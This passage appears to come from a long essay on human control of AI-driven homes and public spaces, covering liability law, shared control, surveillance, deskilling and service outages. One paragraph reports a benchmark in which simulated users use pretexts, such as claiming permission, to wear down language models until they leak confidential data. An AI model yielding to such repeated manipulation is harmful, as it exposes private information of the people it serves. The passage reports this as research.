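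McGee settled with the plaintiffs. Tesla went to trial and argued that he bore all the blame, according to Jalopnik's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Judgement Over Fatal 2019 Autopilot Crash*. In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that the jury awarded $19.5 million in compensation to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages. Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026.

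Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. In July, the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) filed a brief supporting Tesla. So did the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia, who asked the court to reverse the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That limit would reduce the punitive damages to about $128 million. The plaintiffs replied in September that the jury had heard enough evidence to find that Tesla had misled McGee about Autopilot's safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). The appeal was still pending on 9 November, when Curley's (2026) *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* reported Tesla's argument that the driver's recklessness, not a defect,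 had caused the crash.

McGee took his eyes off the road, so he was not simply a crumple zone. But the jury did not put all the blame on him, and it considered the company's conduct separately. In the case of the flat, a jury could likewise ask both whether the daughter should have rung her father and whether the app had encouraged her not to by displaying "sleeping" with no hint of doubt. Few such cases reach a verdict. Jalopnik reports, citing Electrek, that Tesla has settled at least four other Autopilot lawsuits since the jury's decision.

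### What the tenant needs afterwards

A tenant who is harmed first needs someone to write to. If the sensor maker, the platform and the model provider each refer him to the next company, it helps him little that they are answerable in principle. One company should be named in advance as the duty holder. It must receive the claim, investigate it and reply by a fixed date, then settle with the others over their shares. The obvious candidate is the company that sells the assistant for use in homes, because it chose the model, approved the update and, unlike the tenant, has contracts with the suppliers. The landlord would remain answerable for how he mounted the sensor.

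The tenant also needs evidence, and most of it is on other people's servers. A useful record of Thursday night would contain something like this:

| What to record | Entry for 10:41 p.m. |
|---|---|
| Input | Loud thump, then no movement; body about 30 cm above the floor, give or take 30 cm |
| Versions | Model 5.1, installed on Tuesday to replace 5.0 |
| Conclusion | Asleep 0.81, fallen 0.17, other 0.02 |
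| Rule | Send an alert if "fallen" is 0.25 or higher |
| Action | None |
| Overrides and changes | No overrides; sensor moved in March, position not checked |

If this record includes the raw readings, an independent tester could replay the night, and the daughter could learn more from that than from any statement the companies issue. If model 5.0 gives "fallen" a score of 0.46 on the same readings, the update made a difference. If model 5.1 gives 0.62 on readings from the sensor's old position, moving the sensor for the landlord's painting also made a difference.

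A log that lists only what a system did would contain nothing for Thursday night, because the harm came from an alert the assistant did not send. The system therefore also has to record its decisions not to act. That means keeping data from the tenant's bedroom, which he may reasonably dislike. One compromise is to store the raw readings inside the flat and delete them after 30 days unless he or someone acting for him reports an injury. He should get a copy directly, since the company that holds the original may become the defendant.

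A remedy should include money, an explanation and a correction, because other people may have the same bedside sensor and the same version of the model. The amount of money needs careful calculation, because the assistant did not break the tenant's hip but did add more than nine hours to the tenant's time on the floor. A doctor would have to judge how much worse that delay made the injury.

### What EU law adds

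If the flat is in the European Union, the tenant can draw on four laws, which overlap only partly. The human oversight duties in the AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) apply only to high-risk systems. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them. Article 12 requires automatic logs. Article 26 requires deployers, who use a system professionally, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to keep the logs for at least six months. The daughter would not be a deployer, because she uses the assistant privately.

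The AI Act's high-risk duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

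Most household systems will fall outside these duties even then. Annex III does not list lighting, heating schedules, robot vacuum cleaners, ordinary smart locks or general voice assistants. A household product can still qualify if EU law requires an independent body to assess it and the AI is either the product itself or a safety component of it. An AI-controlled gas valve might qualify. Outside the home, Annex III covers safety components used to manage road traffic, which could include parts of an adaptive traffic signal.

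The fall sensor's status depends largely on how its maker describes it. It would probably be high-risk if the maker sells it as a medical device that needs independent assessment, but not if the maker sells it as a wellbeing product. A company's marketing department can thus influence whether the tenant gets oversight and logs, even though an undetected fall would harm him just as much either way.

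Article 50, which has applied since 2 August 2026, extends beyond high-risk systems. Providers must ensure that people know when they are interacting with an AI system, unless it is obvious. This duty covers an assistant that talks to the tenant, but it does not require anyone to explain why the assistant stayed silent on Thursday. The AI Act also does not give him a claim for damages. AIhub notes that the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier, then withdrew it.

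Under Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, people generally have a right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that affects them significantly. Classifying an injured tenant as asleep arguably counts. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice held that even a credit score is such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The right to have a person review the decision doesn't help the tenant while he is lying on the floor. Article 15 is more useful afterwards, because it lets him obtain his personal data and, where Article 22 applies, meaningful information about the logic involved. In 2025 the Court held that a company must explain, in terms the person can understand, the procedure and principles it actually applied.

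The Data Act, which has applied since 12 September 2025, gives users of connected products free access to the data their use generates and lets them have it sent to someone else, such as an independent tester. The Act covers sensor readings but not the conclusions that software derives from them. The tenant could use it to get the readings of the thump and the 30 centimetres, but would need the GDPR to get the label "asleep". If his daughter bought the sensor, she may be the user under the Data Act. The company would then need a legal basis, such as his consent, to give her his data.

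For compensation, the new Product Liability Directive, Directive 2024/2853, matters most. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, while older ones stay under a directive of 1985. Manufacturers are liable for injuries that defective products cause, whether or not they were negligent, and the definition of a product now includes software. Several of its rules fit the missed fall closely:

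- A court judging whether a product is defective must consider its ability to keep learning, and, if its very purpose is to prevent damage, any failure to do so.
- A manufacturer cannot escape by showing that the product was safe when sold if the defect came from a software update under its control.
- Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. If the defendant refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
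- If several companies are liable for the same damage, the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them.

These rules remove much of the worry about the culpability gap, because the tenant does not have to find a guilty engineer, but some gaps remain. A manufacturer can still defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, though countries may restrict this defence. This is the directive's closest equivalent to Matthias's excuse, but it is much narrower because it depends on what anyone could have known, not on what the company knew. The directive also exempts free open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so a household that builds its own fall detector from volunteers' code may have nobody to sue. Nor does the directive cover the landlord, because he did not make any of the products,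 so a claim against him would depend on the lease and national law.

The date of sale is also a problem. If the tenant's sensor went on sale in 2025, the old directive probably governs it, and lawyers have long disputed how far that directive covers software. He might argue that Tuesday's update changed the sensor so much that the law should treat it as a new product, but a court could easily disagree, since the update only replaced version 5.0 with 5.1.

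### An insurer that pays first

In Great Britain, the tenant would have a weaker product claim. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 also makes producers liable without proof of negligence, but it was written for goods, and it is unclear whether it covers software supplied on its own. The tenant would also have to prove the defect without the EU's new presumptions.

British law on self-driving cars offers a better model. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a named company must take responsibility for how an authorised car drives itself. The person in the driving seat cannot be prosecuted for how the car drives during that time, which protects the person most likely to become a moral crumple zone. The government plans to have the scheme fully in place in the second half of 2027. Under a 2018 Act, when an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer compensates the victim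 first and then recovers the money from whoever was at fault. A similar rule for safety devices in the home would let the tenant pay for his care while the three companies and the landlord argued over their shares of the liability.

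## Who controls a shared home or a public space

Compensation may pay for the tenant's care, but his daughter wants to be sure he never spends another night on the floor. She offers to buy a camera for his bedroom. He refuses, because he doesn't want anyone watching him in bed. The camera would also record the carer who comes each morning to wash and dress him, and nobody has asked whether she agrees to this.

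Four people have some claim to be "the user", so giving control to "the user" does not settle this. The daughter opened the supplier's account and would pay for the camera. The tenant lives in the flat, the landlord owns it, and the carer works there for an hour a day. Sikder, Babun and colleagues, in *Who's Controlling My Device?*, observe that traditional access control assumes a single trusted user, whereas people who share a home have conflicting and changing demands.

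### How one person ends up in charge

In most shared homes, nobody decides who will control the devices. In *Who's In Control?*, Geeng and Roesner (2019) studied 18 people in shared smart homes, half of whom had pushed for the devices. They interviewed participants and had them answer short questions during their daily lives. Whoever installed the devices had an outsized role in choosing, controlling and fixing them. Participants voiced few privacy worries about the people they lived with, though this may reflect who volunteered for the study.

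*We Just Use What They Give Us* (Koshy, Park and colleagues, 2021) calls the people who add new functions "pilots" and everyone else "passengers". Pilots are often men. A Danish doctoral thesis, *Resisting or Embracing the Smart Home?*, draws on 26 people in 15 households and finds that installing and maintaining the devices appears to be mainly men's work.

Even an app can divide control unequally between people who share a home. In *Control in Context* (2026), a qualitative study by Zaidi, Karanika and colleagues, one participant reported that his wife could not change a routine if he had added it in a particular manufacturer's app, a restriction neither of them had chosen.

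### Four ways to settle the camera

An owner's veto is quick to apply once people agree who the owner is. The daughter would own the camera, the landlord owns the wall, and the tenant has the lawful use of the room. If buying the device settled the matter, anyone who bought a camera could use it to watch a relative. Ownership is more useful for deciding who may remove a device than for deciding whom it may record.

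The result of a majority vote depends on who may vote. If the daughter votes for the camera and the tenant and the carer vote against it, the proposal fails by two to one. If the landlord and the daughter's brother, neither of whom will ever undress in front of the camera, also vote for it, the proposal passes by three to two.

Software could instead take account of how much the decision matters to each person. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, describe an assistant with several users as choosing, among the actions that a separate policy permits, the one with the highest value of

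w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ,

where each U is how good the result is for one user and each w is the weight that somebody has given that user. Suppose the camera is worth +8 to the daughter, −5 to the tenant and −2 to the carer. With equal weights the total is +1, so the camera goes in, although two of the three oppose it. Letting the daughter decide as owner amounts to giving her all the weight.

With separate permissions for each person, the daughter might receive alerts but no pictures, and the carer might be able to close the camera's shutter while she works. Umbrello lists closing the security cameras for a guest as one of the intentions a home assistant should respond to. Permissions work well for things people can use separately, such as the lights in two bedrooms, but a camera records everyone in view. Permissions can limit who watches the recording, but the daughter still can't watch her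 father's morning without seeing the carer too.

A protected minimum removes some options before anybody votes or adds up the numbers. In the flat it might consist of two rules:

- nobody puts a camera in a bedroom or bathroom without the consent of the person who sleeps or washes there;
- nobody records another person in secret.

The daughter can't waive the rule about bedrooms for her father, and he can't waive the rule about secrecy for the carer. In Yang and colleagues' terms, these rules are part of the policy that limits the choice, so they hold however worried the daughter is.

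Illinois has had something similar for nursing homes since 2016. A resident may have a camera in the room, but a roommate must also consent, and either of them can set conditions, such as having it turned off while they dress. If a doctor finds that a resident can no longer understand the decision, a relative may be able to consent instead, but not if the resident objects. Staff have no veto and learn about the camera from a sign.

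That seems a fair balance in the tenant's case too. Some older people want a camera because they are afraid of a carer, and a veto for carers would protect the bad ones. The minimum also carries a risk, because without a camera the tenant could fall again and lie there for hours. But a competent adult may take that risk, as the tenant already does by living alone.

There may be options besides installing a camera or doing nothing. *Design for Human Autonomy* (Pesch, van de Poel and colleagues, 2025) lists four strategies for designers whose values conflict. They can look for the best overall trade-off, set a minimum for each value, specify a value differently, or invent something that avoids the conflict. The daughter has specified safety as being able to see her father, but she needs to know whether he is on the floor. A pressure sensor under the mattress could alert her whenever he has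 been out of bed for more than 20 minutes at night, and it would have done so on the Thursday he fell. It would not film his body or the carer. It could reveal how often he goes to the bathroom, so it should alert her only to long absences.

This is probably the best solution for the flat, provided the tenant agrees. The other methods are still useful once the minimum is in place. For example, two healthy residents could reasonably take turns setting the living-room temperature or vote on it.

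### Permissions in real homes

In *Understanding and Improving Security and Privacy in Multi-User Smart Homes*, Zeng and Roesner (2019) tested separate permissions with a phone app that could restrict a device to certain people, to people who were in the house, or to children with an adult nearby. Anyone without permission could send a request for a more privileged user to approve or deny. Seven households in the Seattle area, with 19 active participants, used the app for about a month.

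Most households tried the restrictions for a few days and then settled on the least restrictive setting. Participants mostly explained this by saying that they trusted each other. They also wanted to turn off forgotten lights from anywhere, which the location limits prevented. Only a flat shared by three roommates kept any restrictions. Each roommate controlled the light in their own bedroom, and none ever tried to switch another's.

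Even among people who trusted each other, permissions followed the existing division of power. One woman gave her husband a child-level account because he had paired some devices several times and caused confusion. She also wanted her nanny to be able to control the lights only from inside the house. Only administrators could change such settings, so neither the husband nor the nanny could have restricted her similarly.

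These households were cooperative, and each had at least one enthusiast. Zeng and Roesner excluded homes with domestic abuse. The study is good evidence that many couples and roommates won't bother with detailed permissions, but the tenant and his carer have less power than most of its participants. In earlier interviews, which Zeng and Roesner summarise, some residents didn't know that cameras were sending automatic notifications to their landlord.

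The carer is a bystander, someone who is sensed or affected by a system she did not choose and cannot configure. For *Balancing Power Dynamics in Smart Homes* (2022), Bernd, Abu-Salma and colleagues interviewed 25 childcare workers in the United States about cameras in their employers' homes. The workers' attitudes often depended on what the employers did with the footage and on whether a camera seemed likely to make a bad working relationship worse. The difference in power between workers and employers also affected whether the workers felt able to set conditions. So the tenant's carer would know about a camera from a sign on the bedroom door, but she might not dare to object if the daughter pays her wages.

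### When one resident turns the devices on another

Apthorpe and colleagues (2022), in *You, Me, and IoT*, interviewed 13 people and surveyed 508 about how connected devices affected their relationships. They found that the devices improved relationships in some households and caused or worsened conflict in others, including over surveillance and mistrust. Coercive control is the extreme case, a pattern of monitoring, threats and isolation that one person uses to dominate another, often a partner.

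In 2018 the *New York Times* reporter Nellie Bowles interviewed more than 30 people about domestic abuse through smart home devices, including victims, their lawyers and shelter workers. One woman's air conditioner switched off without her touching it. The code on another's front door changed every day, and she could not work out why. A third kept hearing the doorbell when nobody was there. Because these devices also act automatically, an abuser can pass off his remote commands as a malfunction, and the victim may begin to doubt her judgement.

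Such abuse rarely requires technical skill. *A Stalker's Paradise* (Freed, Palmer and colleagues, 2018), a study of how abusive partners exploit technology of all kinds, drew on 89 participants and found that many abusers used ordinary apps and accounts they had access to. Security software that looks for intruders will not stop a husband who logs in with his own password, and separate permissions don't help if he is the administrator who grants them.

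An activity log that records who gave each command would expose the trick with the doorbell. It would also show the husband when his wife leaves the house, so she needs to be able to read the log without his knowing and hide her own entries from him. Removing him from the account may be dangerous because he will notice, and advocates for victims advise planning for that moment.

The protected minimum matters most here, since it can override the account holder. A 2024 California law applies this idea to cars. If a survivor of abuse submits the required proof, the carmaker must end another person's remote access to the car within two business days. Suppliers of smart locks and cameras could offer a similar procedure. They would also need to require proof, because an abuser could otherwise use the procedure to lock out the victim.

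### An assistant with several residents

An AI agent that takes requests from everyone in a home must decide whose requests to follow and what it may reveal to whom. Some researchers give it a simple rule. In one scenario in *MAP* (2025), when residents' schedules conflict, a care robot serves them in alphabetical order by name. Everybody can check that rule, but it always puts Aaron before Zoe. In another scenario, roommates have agreed on a normal temperature of 70 degrees Fahrenheit (about 21 Celsius), which is a better starting point because the people who live with the temperature chose it.

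*Negotiating Comfort* (2025) simulates families choosing a heating level, with a language model playing each member. The model playing a passive and careless character wrote that it "might not push for the lowest possible temperature", to avoid a disagreement. This is weak evidence about real families, but it illustrates a risk for designers. An assistant that considers only what people push for will give less to a tenant who hates being a nuisance.

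Yang and colleagues tested 26 language models in office scenarios with several simulated users at once. Most models carried out instructions less accurately when users' requests conflicted. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, fell from 94.2 per cent to 86.8. In another test, each model guarded confidential information, such as salaries, that only certain users were allowed to see. Other users tried to get it through tricks such as pretending to have permission. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round of conversation to 91.1 by the tenth. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.9 for privacy, but only 60.4 for helping users who were entitled to an answer.

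In the flat, this would matter if the tenant had told the assistant not to discuss his nights with his daughter. She might ask every day, with a new reason each time, and eventually get an answer. An assistant that refused everything would be no better, because it might also withhold the record from his doctor. The platform should therefore check whether the person asking may see the information before passing it to the model. Yang and colleagues recommend such external checks, although they warn that filtering requests may not be enough.

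In one of their scenarios, the chief executive's instructions outrank an engineer's. They stress that this fixed ranking is part of the test, not a recommendation, and that authority should come from explicit rules about ownership, delegation and consent. Such rules would be harder to write for a family than for an office, because paying the bills does not give a daughter a manager's authority over her father.

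### Places people cannot refuse

The tenant can argue with his daughter and, if he loses the argument, cover the camera. Someone crossing a public square can do neither, and their only way to refuse may be to take another route. They can't do that if they have to cross the square to reach the hospital.

Norbert Streitz, one of the 32 experts who wrote the 2019 article, has long worried about such places. Streitz (2019), in *Citizen-Centered Design for Human-Technology Symbiosis*, contrasts two kinds of smart space. In one, algorithms control the surroundings and people lose the role of operator, supposedly because they cause the errors. In the other, the space collects data, does a first analysis and offers suggestions, so that people can make better-informed decisions themselves. In 2005, he and his colleagues called the first kind system-oriented, importunate smartness and the second people-oriented,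 empowering smartness. Streitz argues that "humans should own the loop" rather than just have a place in it.

A sign that shows how many spaces are free in each car park is empowering in this sense, because drivers still choose where to go. A system that closes a street to traffic whenever it forecasts a jam makes the decision for them. This distinction doesn't settle every case, because nobody wants to approve each change of a traffic light, and a safety circuit that stops conflicting green lights has to act alone. It also matters which people become smarter. The bedroom camera would empower the daughter but leave her father without a say, and a city's sensors may provide information to the traffic department but not to residents.

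Streitz also warns of sensors that passers-by cannot see, in street lights and parked cars. San Diego had already installed more than 3,000 street lights with cameras, which the city presented mainly as a way to save energy and count traffic. Police began using the footage in 2018, and many residents learned of the cameras only in 2019.

### What happened in Toronto

Toronto had the chance to debate the sensors before anyone installed them. In October 2017 Waterfront Toronto, a public body created by the federal, provincial and city governments, chose Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, to plan Quayside, a district on 12 acres of former docklands. The company's full plan, published in June 2019, ran to more than 1,500 pages. It proposed timber buildings, heated pavements, tunnels for delivery robots, and traffic signals that would give slow walkers more time. Sensors would supply data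 to many of these services, and an independent "urban data trust" would decide who could collect data in public spaces. The company also proposed extending its ideas to a larger area of about 190 acres.

Ann Cavoukian, a former privacy commissioner of Ontario, had resigned as an adviser to the company in October 2018 after learning that other firms in the district might not have to remove identifying details from data as they collected it. She wanted every firm to do so. In 2019, the Canadian Civil Liberties Association sued Waterfront Toronto and the three governments, and residents started a campaign called Block Sidewalk. Many critics objected more to a private company drafting rules that they thought elected bodies should make than to any particular sensor.

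On 31 October 2019, Sidewalk Labs accepted new terms that returned the project to 12 acres, dropped the data trust and left public authorities to set the rules for data. The company withdrew in May 2020, early in the pandemic, citing economic uncertainty.

The objections almost certainly changed the plan. It is harder to say whether they also ended it, because the new terms made the project less attractive to the company just before the pandemic unsettled the property market. The project was never built, so no one can know how residents would have fared.

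### Which collective controls have changed a system

On-site notices have the weakest record. The property company Cadillac Fairview put cameras with facial analysis software in information kiosks at 12 Canadian shopping centres. It argued that it had informed visitors through stickers on the entrance doors that referred them to its privacy policy. In 2020 Canadian privacy commissioners rejected this argument and found that the company had collected about five million images without valid consent. Publicity and the commissioners' investigation had already led the company to suspend the cameras in 2018, after a visitor noticed the software on a kiosk's screen.

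Public registers help people who already want to investigate. Amsterdam and Helsinki opened registers of the algorithms they use in September 2020, and since December 2021 Amsterdam has also required organisations to report sensors they place in public spaces. The usefulness of a register depends on what organisations enter in it. In February 2024 the British government made entries compulsory for its departments, but that November the *Guardian* found that no department had registered a system since. It is hard to find clear cases in which a register by itself led a city to change or stop a system.

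Panels can delay a system and force officials to defend it, but politicians may overrule the panels. After protests in San Diego, the mayor ordered the street-light cameras switched off in September 2020 until the city had rules for surveillance technology. The council later created a privacy advisory board. In 2023 the board opposed a police plan for 500 new street lights with cameras and number-plate readers, and the council approved the plan anyway.

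Bans change more, at least for the organizations they cover. In May 2019 San Francisco became the first large American city to ban its own agencies from using facial recognition. Five years later the *Washington Post* reported that the city's police had asked outside agencies to run searches for them at least five times. Those requests breached the ban, but a police force with its own system would probably have run far more searches. The ban did not cover private shops, so shoppers could still encounter the technology there.

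Procurement conditions take effect earlier, when a city can still refuse to sign. Amsterdam's standard terms, published in 2020, require suppliers to provide the information needed to explain an algorithm's decisions and to audit it. There is little public evidence yet that any supplier has redesigned a product because of them. The closest example is Toronto's renegotiation. Waterfront Toronto controlled the project and could say no, and the company gave up its data trust and most of the land within months. Tenants could try the same on a smaller scale. If a whole building needs new heating controllers, a tenants' association could press the landlord to order only models with an 18-degree minimum and a bedside button.

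## How people and systems change each other over time

If the tenants' association succeeds and the landlord installs controllers with an 18-degree minimum and a bedside button, residents may live with them for 15 years. In that time the controllers will learn from the residents' behaviour, which will change as the residents get used to the controllers. A controller therefore learns partly from the effects of its own earlier actions. This loop makes the relationship a symbiosis, whether it helps the residents, harms them or does neither.

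Tong calls this process co-adaptation and presents it as the way people and AI come to understand each other. A person corrects the software, and its output changes what the person expects and does. But one side can do most of the adapting.

### Who moves towards whom

A small model with invented numbers illustrates the problem. A woman moves into the flat upstairs, where the heating starts at 19 degrees. She prefers 22. Each day the system closes 30 per cent of the gap between the setting and her preference, and her preference shifts by 10 per cent of the gap towards the setting. On the first day the setting rises by 0.9 degrees and her preference falls by 0.3. The gap shrinks from 3 degrees to 1.8, and then by another 40 per cent every day. If s is the system's rate and r is hers, they meet at

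(s × 22 + r × 19) / (s + r) = (0.3 × 22 + 0.1 × 19) / 0.4 = 21.25 degrees.

If the rates are swapped, so that she adapts three times as fast as the system, they meet at 19.75.

| Day | Gap in both cases | System adapts faster: setting, preference | She adapts faster: setting, preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 19.00, 22.00 | 19.00, 22.00 |
| 1 | 1.80 | 19.90, 21.70 | 19.30, 21.10 |
| 2 | 1.08 | 20.44, 21.52 | 19.48, 20.56 |
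| 4 | 0.39 | 20.96, 21.35 | 19.65, 20.04 |
| Eventually | 0 | 21.25, 21.25 | 19.75, 19.75 |

Suppose she briefly overrides the setting on any day when the gap is more than half a degree. Her overrides stop on day 4 in both cases, so the supplier's override log looks the same. If the supplier takes an absence of overrides to mean she is satisfied, it will count her as satisfied both times, although in the second case she gave up 2.25 of the 3 degrees she wanted. The supplier could distinguish the two cases only if it had a record of her original preference.

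The model is crude, because real preferences don't shift by a fixed percentage, and a woman with arthritis may never get used to 20 degrees. But it shows that the result can favour somebody else even if nobody deceives her. For example, a landlord who pays for the fuel saves money if the controller learns slowly.

### Evidence that preferences move

People get used to different temperatures. In a 1998 study of thermal comfort, Richard de Dear and Gail Brager combined about 21,000 sets of measurements from 160 buildings, mostly offices. In buildings where people could open the windows, the temperatures they found comfortable followed the weather outside more than their clothing could explain. In centrally air-conditioned buildings, people were comfortable within a narrower range. De Dear and Brager attributed part of the difference to what people had come to expect. However, they were comparing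 different buildings, so other differences between the occupants may also have contributed.

In a randomised experiment at the OECD in Paris, reported in 2013, Zachary Brown and colleagues lowered the default setting on office thermostats in winter. A 1-degree cut lowered the temperature occupants chose by an average of 0.38 degrees. A 2-degree cut had less effect, perhaps because more people felt cold enough to turn the dial. The experiment shows that a setting people leave alone is weak evidence of what they want. It doesn't show that anybody came to like a cooler office, since some may not have bothered to change the setting.

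Some of the evidence on recommender software comes from simulation. Pesch and colleagues describe a model of a book recommender in which hidden influence shifted simulated readers' preferences away from their original intentions. The simulation shows that such drift can happen, but it doesn't measure how often it happens to real readers. Both halves of the heating model therefore have some support, but evidence that follows the whole loop in real homes for several years is hard to find.

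### Skills that fade without practice

Bainbridge warned that people lose skills they seldom use. The most discussed recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced software that marks suspicious growths on the screen, and used it only on some days. The researchers looked only at examinations done without it. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations in the three months before the software was introduced, and in 22.4 per cent of 648 in the three months after.

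That is a large drop for such experienced doctors, but the software may not have caused it. The researchers did not randomly assign patients to the periods before and after the software arrived, and the later patients were slightly younger and more often men. But the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study did not report how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which affects how much they find. The doctors may also have been busier. In reactions collected by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London noted that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the software arrived.

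*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), has since found none. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI software, then with it, then without it again. The share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres was 29.7 per cent in the first phase and 30.0 per cent in the last. Less experienced doctors did better while they had the software, but showed no significant lasting gain or loss.

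Both results may be right. The Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade after doctors stop using it. Their trial could also have missed a modest effect, because three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, and all the doctors had gained practice in the meantime. Together, the studies provide suggestive evidence of a temporary loss of skill but only weak evidence of a lasting one.

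Everyday navigation may be a closer comparison for smart homes than colonoscopy is. In a 2020 study, Louisa Dahmani and Véronique Bohbot tested 50 regular drivers and retested 13 of them three years later. Those who had used satellite navigation more in the meantime showed a steeper decline in spatial memory. With only 13 people retested, this finding is little more than a reason for further research.

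The medical results apply to homes only in a general way. Finding an adenoma is a trained visual skill that doctors practise several times a day, while running a flat involves many simpler skills. The tenant needs to remember how to set the boiler by hand and to check the lock before bed, and his daughter needs to notice from his voice that he is ill. Simple skills may come back quickly, but a household may get no practice until the system fails, while the Polish doctors still worked without the software on some days. The household may still be better off while the system works, much as doctors tend to find more adenomas with the software on. In 44 randomised trials that Zhou cites, the detection rate was 44.7 per cent with the software and 36.7 per cent without it.

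### When the service stops

Smart homes stop working more often than households may expect. An outage hit Google Home on 17 and 18 August 2026. Schenck (2026), in *Google Home devices should now be up and running again*, reports that affected devices silently failed to respond to voice commands. According to International Business Times Australia's *Google Nest and Home Devices Down?*, some scheduled routines also failed, and rebooting or resetting the devices did not help because the fault was on Google's side. If the tenant relied on a routine to turn up the heating at six, he could have woken in a cold flat with no error message.

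During an outage at Amazon's cloud business on 20 October 2025, people reported that their Ring doorbells and Alexa speakers had stopped working. Amazon traced the problem to the system that converts web addresses into the numerical addresses computers use (OPB's *Amazon cloud computing outage disrupts Snapchat, Ring and many other online services* (2025)). Some owners of Eight Sleep's internet-connected beds, which cost over $2,000, found them overheating or stuck upright. A bed that keeps heating when it loses its connection has no safe state to fall back on. The Express Tribune's *AWS outage leaves Eight Sleep smart beds stuck and overheating* (2025) reports that users then demanded functions that work offline.

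Companies also end services permanently. According to 9to5Mac, Belkin stopped supporting the app and cloud features of many Wemo devices on 31 January 2026, though devices already set up with Apple's HomeKit kept working through it. Neato, which made robot vacuum cleaners, closed in 2023. Its parent company began phasing out the cloud service in October 2025, which left owners without app controls. Tom's Guide's *What happens to your smart home devices when the company vanishes?* (2026) recommends devices that support Matter, a shared standard that lets compatible products communicate within the home. Matter keeps basic functions working, but some devices still need the maker's app for setup or remote access.

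Governments can cut the connection too. Sibnet's *Умная техника в России «съехала с катушек»* reports complaints from Russian owners whose sockets, kettles and cameras no longer responded to their apps, possibly because the state regulator had blocked foreign cloud services. The report's estimate that the regulator had blocked up to 85 per cent of the relevant addresses comes from unnamed experts, so it may be unreliable.

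The most serious cases concern personal alarms, such as the pendants that older people press after a fall. Britain is replacing its old telephone lines with digital ones, and some alarms built for the old lines do not work on the new ones. Two Virgin Media O2 customers died after their alarms failed, according to Digital Health's *Digital Switchover paused after personal alarms failed*. The government had no information on whether the failures contributed to the deaths, and the company said it had no reason to think the switch played any part. Phone companies then signed a charter limiting forced moves to the new network, according to the UK government's *New measures to better protect vulnerable customers agreed with telecoms firms*. About 1.8 million British households use a personal alarm, and Which?'s *Lives potentially at risk as firms sell personal alarms that won't work* found older,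 incompatible models still on sale before the final switch in January 2027.

These reports show that a household can depend on companies it has never dealt with. The tenant's daughter chose the alarm supplier, but a change by the phone company could disable the alarm. None of the reports includes the number of people harmed.

### What trials of assistive homes have found

Dependence may be worth the risk if the benefits are large enough. In trials, the benefits have been smaller than advertising suggests, at least on the outcomes measured.

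England's Whole System Demonstrator trial compared telecare, such as alarms and home sensors, with usual care for 2,600 people with social care needs, randomly assigning whole general practices to one or the other. Over 12 months, 46.8 per cent of the telecare group and 49.2 per cent of the usual care group went into hospital, a difference that could be due to chance. A companion study of nearly 1,200 participants found small benefits in mental wellbeing. ATTILA, another English trial, gave 495 people with dementia either a full package of assistive technology or a basic one that included smoke detectors and a pendant alarm. The full package did not significantly lengthen the time they could live at home.

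These null results are important because both trials were randomised and fairly large. ATTILA's comparison group also had alarms, so the results don't show that alarms are useless. Both trials tested older equipment, and a current assistant may do better or worse. The main outcomes could also miss much of what a disabled person values, such as being able to turn off a lamp without calling for help.

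Evidence on falls is more encouraging but less reliable. A French study of 194 frail older people, published in 2012, compared those who had automatic lighting along the path from the bed and a remote alarm service with those who had neither. Over a year, about 30 per cent of the equipped group and half of the others fell at home. If the lighting explains the difference, the tenant's hall light may be the most useful device in his flat. But the equipped group was not chosen at random, and because its members had both the lights and the alarm service, the effects of the two can't be separated.

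Estimates of how much energy smart thermostats save depend heavily on who gets them. Nest's 2015 analysis of customers' bills put the average saving at 10 to 12 per cent of heating and 15 per cent of cooling, but people who buy a Nest may already want to cut their bills. For *The Human Perils of Scaling Smart Technologies* (2022), Alec Brandon and colleagues installed smart thermostats in randomly chosen homes and followed energy use for 18 months. They found little evidence of a meaningful saving. Nearly four million thermostat event records suggested that people's own adjustments had reduced the savings engineers expected. That result is disappointing for energy policy but not necessarily bad for the households, some of which may have chosen comfort over lower bills.

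### When small delegations add up

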